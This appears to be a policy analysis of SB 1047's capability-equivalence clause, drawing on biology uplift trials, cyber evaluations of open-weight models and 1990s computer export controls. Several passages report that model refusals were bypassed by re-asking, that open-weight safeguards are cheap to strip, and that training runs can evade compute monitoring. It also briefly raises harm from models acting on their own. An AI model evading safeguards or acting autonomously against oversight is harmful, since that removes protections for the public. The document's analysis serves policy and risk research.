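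Marginal risk and adaptation concern different parts of the formula. Adaptation lowers *p* or *d*. The claim in a marginal-risk argument is only that one more model doesn't raise *N*, and *p* and *d* may both still be high. A building is insecure if a thousand people have a key to it, even though cutting one more copy changes little.

Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can also mislead. If ten successive models each make an attack 10 percent easier than the one before, every release looks minor, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times easier. Kapoor and colleagues avoid part of this problem by first asking what the risk would be without any open models. The spring drafts of SB 1047 went further by using a world without any covered model as the baseline. That baseline had faults, but it would have stopped developers from using one dangerous model to excuse the next.

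A comparison on release day can also miss later changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible abilities, but notes that further training can weaken its safety protections. It proposes repeating the comparison when specified changes occur. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

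The marginal argument is strong when applied to the widening of the clause. Open-weight models reached the lower stand-in for the 2024 reference in January 2025, so a developer who trains a model of that quality in 2029 gives attackers little that they could not already download. But if the 2024 level was dangerous, a safety law most needed to prevent the first release at that level, and duties on developers who reach it later are a poor substitute.

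### Whether the 2024 level was dangerous

All this assumes that the level was worth controlling. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the longest series of results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later models exceeded it by up to 60 percent. The 2024 models were much weaker at cyber tasks. On one measure, they succeeded just over 10 percent of the time early that year. Until 2025, AISI had not seen a model complete cyber tasks that usually require ten years of experience.

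Developers' own risk ratings support the same conclusion. OpenAI rated both o1 and GPT-4.5, which stand in for the reference model, as medium risk for chemical and biological weapons and low risk for cyber. Under its current framework, a "High" model has capabilities that "significantly increase *existing risk vectors for severe harm*". OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The first model OpenAI launched as High in cyber was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, according to its system card.

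These were all precautions, since the companies had not shown that their models had crossed a line but could not rule it out. Companies also have mixed motives when they rate their own products. Still, the gap in ability is fairly large. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology when it came out in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 12 points above GPT-4.5 and 7 above o1.

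OpenAI had warned earlier, in the system card for Deep Research, a tool from early 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner quotes this warning and concludes that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun. If that is right, the 2024 level was too low to be dangerous in biology by perhaps a few months of progress. For cyber, it was too low by more than a year.

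### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Ratings of this kind rest mainly on tests of models, but harm in biology requires people to do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do such work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

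Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate.

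Hong's group had expected far more successes and planned the trial around completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. A separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

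Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

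The trial is especially relevant to the clause because the available models included GPT-4.5, the lower stand-in for the reference. They also included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August 7, both of which their developers had treated as high-risk in biology. If those models gave novices only modest help, a model at the 2024 level presumably gave no more. Judging by this one trial, which had nine successes, a law that treated every model at that level as hazardous would have been wrong about novices in 2025.

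The trial does not show that this level of capability is safe for everyone. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But the trial provides no evidence about people with scientific training, who can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer specialised models make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better.

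Models helped novices much more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and models working alone often beat novices who used them. An equivalence clause judges models by benchmarks, which are much more like Zhang's questions than like Hong's laboratory. It could therefore have covered a model for scoring well on tests even if the model gave little practical help.

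The reason for the weak laboratory result matters for what comes next. Many people attribute the result to tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on practice. This fits with Hong and colleagues' participants rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the transcripts by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kind of problem.

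Better models may never help novices much if practical skill was the barrier, but if the barrier was bad advice, it is already shrinking. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This suggests that a dangerous level of capability exists somewhat above the 2024 level, and that models may have reached it since the trial. The 2024 level itself looks no more dangerous than before, since older models presumably gave even worse advice.

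Even then, knowledge is one part of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. Her team found that open-weight models were quite comparable to frontier models in ability, and that the safeguards on open-weight models were trivial and cheap to remove. She therefore puts more hope in obstacles along the whole pathway than in any single safeguard: control of information and materials, early detection, and a rapid response that can identify the attacker.

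### How soon attackers get frontier cyber ability

The evidence about the length of the buffer is better in cyber. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It used 70 short tasks to test particular skills and several simulated networks to test whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. AISI thinks the 32 steps in one network would take a human expert about 20 hours.

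On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months earlier, including GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have shortened.

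The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trailed by about five months on the short tasks but did worse on the networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was from seven months earlier and had not been at the cyber frontier even then. Its big advantage was price. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Cheaper runs allow more attempts, which raises expected harm even if *p* stays low for each one. The occasional refusals were easy to get around, mostly by asking again.

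In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, however, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at exploiting software weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had already cautioned that its measured gap might not hold for the large jumps in ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag probably depends a good deal on the task and may lengthen again after a sudden advance at the frontier.

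These tests measure when attackers gain an ability, but they can't show how often attacks would succeed, because no one is defending the simulated networks. They also concern the strongest open models, so they give little evidence about what a model on one gaming card can do. A defender with access to the best closed models may be able to repair a weakness in a few days, so four months may be plenty, but a water company with old equipment and a small budget may need years.

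### What would settle the matter

Each side ought to change its mind if certain results came in. The table sets out some that researchers could realistically obtain.

| Evidence | Favours keeping an old level in the law | Favours dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials with people | Models at that level clearly raise completion of a whole procedure, for novices or for trained scientists | A larger trial of stronger models rules out all but slight help |
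| Tests of open-weight models | No open model yet has the ability | Many open models have it, and new ones are no easier to use |
| Records of cyberattacks | Attackers using old models succeed as often as before | Their success rate falls while the models stay in use |
| Trials of defences, such as DNA-order screening | Defences fail against people using old models | Defences hold against people using much newer ones |

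Most of the existing evidence belongs in the first two rows. Hardly any of it measures defences, which is a problem for the adaptation argument because that argument relies on them.

### A level that was too low and a level that has gone out of date

A fixed capability level can be set too low from the start, so that the law covers models that were never dangerous. It can also be right at first but go out of date as society adapts and defences improve until the ability no longer does much harm. People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate often used evidence of one fault to argue about the other. For example, the novice trial may show that the 2024 level was too low for biology, but it is not evidence of adaptation, because the participants faced no new defences. Likewise, a small model that is harmless in 2026 does not prove that dangerous abilities become safe over time if its abilities were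 already harmless in 2024.

The faults need different remedies. If the level was too low, legislators can raise it. If they had set the reference a hundred times higher, at 10^28 FLOP with 2024 methods, the clause would have covered a run of any given size ln(100) / ln(*g*) years later. That is 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 2.6 years if it falls sixfold and 1.7 years if it falls sixteenfold. After the delay, coverage would widen as before.

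The remedy for an outdated level is to remove it at the right time. An expiry date would do that automatically, as a frontier-relative rule in effect does, but both would remove the level even if nobody had built any defences. Removing it based on evidence requires somebody to judge how far *p* and *d* have fallen.

The limited duty exemption in the April text dealt well with a level that was too low, and it could also have dealt with adaptation to some extent. A developer could have argued that new defences had closed off the harms in the bill, much as Scott Alexander expected, but not that its model was safe because similar models were in circulation. Allowing only the first argument was sensible, since the spread of an ability does not by itself protect anyone.

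The weakness is that developers would have had to make the case. A start-up, which can test its own model but not the power grid, would have had to certify that the grid could withstand attacks. A government agency with access to infrastructure operators could judge the grid's resilience much better and publish a finding that developers everywhere might rely on.

Such findings would also have to be separate for each kind of harm. Defences against cyberattacks may improve within months, while defences against engineered disease take years. If a single level of general performance triggered the duties for both, dropping it because one harm had become manageable would also release models from the duties about the other. SB 1047 also covered damage by models acting on their own, a risk that Toner explicitly leaves out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to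 criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

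## Whether duties can reach many small developers

Even if models at some fixed level are dangerous and stay dangerous, a legal duty on everyone who trains one prevents harm only if those people can comply and the state can find the ones who don't. Both conditions are easy to meet when the developers are a handful of rich companies, but the equivalence clause would have extended the duties to many more people.

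Under the spring version of SB 1047, small developers of dangerous models would have owed the full duties because they could not have claimed the limited duty exemption.

### What each duty would demand

The developer had to write a safety and security protocol, name senior staff responsible for it, and make sure people followed it. Large laboratories already did much of this. In April 2024, staff of the California Legislature noted that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. A university group could adapt a laboratory's published protocol in a few weeks. It would have more trouble with the rule that developers follow industry best practice, which included the precautions taken by makers of comparable models. If a rich company adopted expensive safeguards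 for a model, a group that later trained an equally good one might have had to match them. A lone developer could fill in a template, but naming senior staff means little when one person writes, carries out and reviews the plan.

Testing is harder. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. A university group could run published question sets in a few days, but the bill called for assessing whether outside experts could bring out a dangerous ability by further training. A computer science department would need biologists and security specialists to do that. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told legislators that the threshold of $500 million in damage would be "extremely challenging to practically assess" in early tests. Someone working alone could run the question sets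 and little else. A state agency could close much of this gap by publishing a standard set of tests, but it would have to keep the set up to date.

The developer also had to protect the weights from theft and accidental release during training. A large laboratory has security staff, but it also has more to protect, because it spreads a training run over thousands of chips and saves many intermediate copies. A university group could rent a secured machine but would struggle to keep visiting students and shared accounts away from the files. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might have handled security for such groups. A lone developer's model may be under 20 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick, and would be an easy target for a well-funded thief.

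Certification is the easiest duty to perform, because anyone can sign a form, but it is also the easiest to perform badly. A developer could not rely on its claim that a model was safe if it had ignored a risk already identified by an official testing body or by another developer of a comparable model. A laboratory employs people to follow that research, whereas a hobbyist would have to find it, understand it and judge whether it applied.

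The cost of compliance is hard to estimate. Howard names fees, audits and legal advice as barriers for small businesses but gives no amounts. Alexander's guess of less than 1 percent of training cost was for far more expensive models, and staff time alone would raise that share for a small run. One researcher earning $10,000 a month who spent a month on the protocol and tests would cost more than five times as much as the $1,750 project of 2029.

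### What the state would see

The bill's main way of finding developers was to require operators of computing clusters to check their customers. This requirement applied only to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 at the precision usual in training, so about 100,000 of them in one network would qualify. Few if any data centres were that large in spring 2024. At 40 percent of peak speed, such a cluster could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about a month, so the definition suited the compute test well.

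It fit the equivalence clause poorly, because the smallest covered run would shrink while the definition of a cluster stayed the same. The table shows the number of H100 chips needed to finish that run in 30 days, again at 40 percent of peak. The last column shows the largest penalty for a first violation, 10 percent of development cost, assuming the final run is the only cost.

| Smallest covered run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for 30 days | Largest first penalty |
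|---|---|---|---|
| At the reference date | 10^26 | 96,000 | $10 million |
| After two years, if *g* is 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,700 | $125,000 |
| After five years, if *g* is 3 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 400 | $5,600 |
| After five years, if *g* is 6 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 12 | $175 |

A small cloud company that rented out 2,700 chips had no duty to check its customers, but a large one did. By the last row of the table, the large company would have had to identify every customer who rented a dozen chips for a month, though most of them would be using the chips for something else. The penalties would also stop deterring anyone, since the state would spend far more than $5,600 on bringing a case.

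Rental records don't include developers who own their machines. In March 2024 Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 graphics processors for all of its work, according to a Washington Post article that legislative staff quoted, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. If all 68 matched an H100, the group would need about 117 years for a 10^26 FLOP run. It could finish the run in the third row of the table in about six months and the one in the fourth row in less than six days. A person with a dozen chips in a rented unit would be harder to find and contact than a university.

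Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes a similar loss of control on an international scale. It cites efficiency gains of 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that dangerous training runs will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Developers may also learn to split one large run among several small clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Barnett expects monitoring smaller clusters to be more intrusive and thinks skilled developers could disguise their traffic.

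Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier today. But even a small untracked share could be enough for one dangerous training run. Barnett therefore suggests limiting how many AI chips small buyers can purchase directly and encouraging them to rent instead. Renting would make a university's training visible, but it would also make the university dependent on the companies that own the data centres.

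Barnett's plan is for governments that want near certainty, and the paper concedes that monitoring every training run may not suit laws based on liability or company reports. California's bill was closer to those laws. It could work despite some evasion, as tax law does, because a developer that reaches a level of capability after others adds little danger, and rich companies have usually reached new levels first.

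Many of the developers would also be outside California. In the earlier comparison, all four open-weight models that matched a stand-in for the 2024 reference came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, both based in Hangzhou. A state court generally needs a defendant to have some connection to the state, such as sales there. Both companies sell services abroad, so they may have one. A researcher in Hangzhou or Lagos who only posts files on a public website has a much weaker connection, and probably no property in California for a court to seize.

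### Duties at release, hosting or large-scale use

One answer to these difficulties is to attach the duties to a model's release, which is easier to observe than its training. Many developers publish their models on a few websites such as Hugging Face. The state could require developers to file test results when they release a model, and require these sites to check for the filing before listing it.

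This would remove the need to forecast whether a planned run of 10^24 FLOP would be covered, because at release the developer has a finished model and can compare its actual scores with the reference. It would also spare small developers most of the security work. A developer who intends to publish a model has little reason to guard it, except between the end of training and the point when tests show a danger.

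If duties applied only at release, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or lose it to a thief, without ever triggering the law. Barnett's argument for acting before training applies here. But duties before training matter most for the largest laboratories, so a legislature could keep those for developers above a plain compute threshold and give smaller developers duties only at release. That combination seems more feasible than the equivalence clause, though a small developer would still have to do the testing.

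Duties on hosting sites reach a little further, because the site may be in California even when the developer isn't. A site could remove a model that a Hangzhou developer released without a filing. But people who have already downloaded the model can share it directly or post it on a site abroad, so removal would work better against casual users than against determined attackers.

Howard wants the law to regulate applications in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Large-scale use is the easiest activity to find, because a company that serves millions of people has customers, staff and a bank account. Rules on use also suit harms that arise from ordinary business. They do much less against the harms SB 1047 covers, because an attacker may need no customers, only one copy of a model and a few chips.

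### The limits on fast computers in the 1990s

American officials have tried before to regulate a technology at a fixed level of performance while it improved. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, because such machines help in designing weapons. Officials rated computers by their calculated peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in February of that year.

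From January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers. Japan and most of Western Europe were in the first and could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and a few others in the fourth could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned the third tier, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the maximum speed that exporters could sell there without a licence.

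| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| About the start of 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study assessed which computers the government could still control, based on their power, size and price, how easily owners could upgrade them, the number sold, and whether makers sold them through resellers. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control worldwide and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. One reason was that owners replace machines after about two years, and makers then lose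 track of the old ones.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study offered no empirical evidence for its central conclusion. For example, the number of sales at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and his colleagues also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers because, according to the principal author, the government lacked the data. Officials could not explain why they had kept the military limit at 2,000 if everything below 4,000 was uncontrollable.

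GAO also looked at enforcement. Licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, partly because exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was military, which is hard to tell in China. Some companies' records named a reseller instead of the final user. Inspectors could visit a computer after delivery to confirm that it was there, but they could not check what its owner calculated on it. China refused such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

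Congress had meanwhile tightened the rules in response to reports that American computers had reached military research centres in Russia and China. A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, even to a civilian. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

In the summer of 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's new Power Mac G4, exceeded that limit. Motorola rated its 400 MHz G4 chip at an estimated 2,469 MTOPS. Steve Jobs used the restriction in advertising, saying that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations" (Pessimists Archive, *This week the Macintosh turned 40*). Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* also calls it a ban. That was an exaggeration for nearly all of those countries,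 since Apple could sell to civilians there after giving notice and to military buyers with a licence. The restriction was also about to end, as President Clinton had announced higher limits on July 1 and the military limit was due to rise to 6,500 MTOPS on January 23, 2000 (Federal Register, 1999).

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that his department had refused to let the limits rise automatically with technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Officials therefore had to choose each new limit. By February 2001, when the August 2000 changes were still coming fully into effect, they had already announced the next ones. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) calls the increase to 85,000 the sixth revision, and IT World Canada reported the Bush administration's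 increase to 190,000.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) notes that when the White House justified the higher limits on computer exports to Congress, it conceded that computers at every speed had significant military uses. It argued only that machines below the new limits were so widely available that nobody could control them. Officials never defined "widely available". The Defense Department told GAO that computers with four and eight processors would sell in the millions, but an industry study that the department had used put sales of eight-processor models in 2000 below 200,000.

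A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because anyone could link slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of a computer's performance. The latest presidential report also discussed only 22 of the 172 military uses that a 1998 study had found for machines below the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified too. In December 2005, the countries that coordinate these controls adopted a different formula.

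### What carries over to models

A desktop computer reached the 2,000 MTOPS export limit in less than four years, so the limit's coverage widened without a new law. The equivalence clause's coverage would have widened in the same way, but it would have been harder to correct. Presidents could raise the export limits themselves, although Congress slowed some changes by imposing a 180-day wait. Under the April text of SB 1047, the legislature would have had to pass a bill. Computer makers also lobbied for months before the 1999 increase and won over the Senate majority leader. University groups that train models are unlikely to have that kind of influence.

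Cloud companies would probably have had the same trouble as the exporters, who had to judge a customer's purpose without the government's information. Developers also have equivalents of clustering, such as splitting a run among small clusters or distilling a larger model. The 1990s record is also a reason to be wary of claims that a technology is "uncontrollable". In 1998 GAO found that third-tier countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions, so officials may have given up some control earlier than they had to.

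Published models are harder to control than computers were, because anyone can copy a model file, whereas only a few companies make computers and inspectors can visit the machines. However, export controls required sellers to refuse certain customers, while SB 1047 mostly required developers to take care with their own work. A conscientious developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, but Apple could not test what a buyer would do with a Power Mac.

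*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 study by Goodman and two colleagues, set out three premises for effective controls: important military problems must need fast computers, some country of concern must be able to use them that way, and the machines must have features that permit control. The Department of Energy found that year that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs of a new nuclear state, so the first premise failed for the most basic weapons. The equivalence clause had a similar gap for small specialised models.

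### Counting the developers

The most useful missing number is how many developers train a model from scratch each year above a given level of compute, such as 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. The count should also show where they are, whether they own their chips and whether they publish the weights. The forecast by Kumar and Manning starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it can't supply this number. An older count suggests that few were academics. Industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and academics produced three, according to a Stanford report mentioned in the California Legislature's staff analysis. But that count covers only models judged significant, and training has become much cheaper since then.

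In a trial, a dozen university groups could follow the bill's text for models they are already training and record the hours and money they spend on compliance. Cloud companies could search a year of billing records for customers who bought enough compute for a covered run and check how many of them were training models. To assess duties on websites that host models, researchers would need to know what share of a model's downloads still comes from the main websites a month after one of them removes it.

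If the law covered a few dozen developers a year, nearly all of them companies or institutes in cooperating countries, an agency could write to each one, and duties on training would be workable even for fairly cheap models. If it covered several thousand, many of them abroad and using their own machines, those duties would mostly bind careful people who were unlikely to cause harm anyway.
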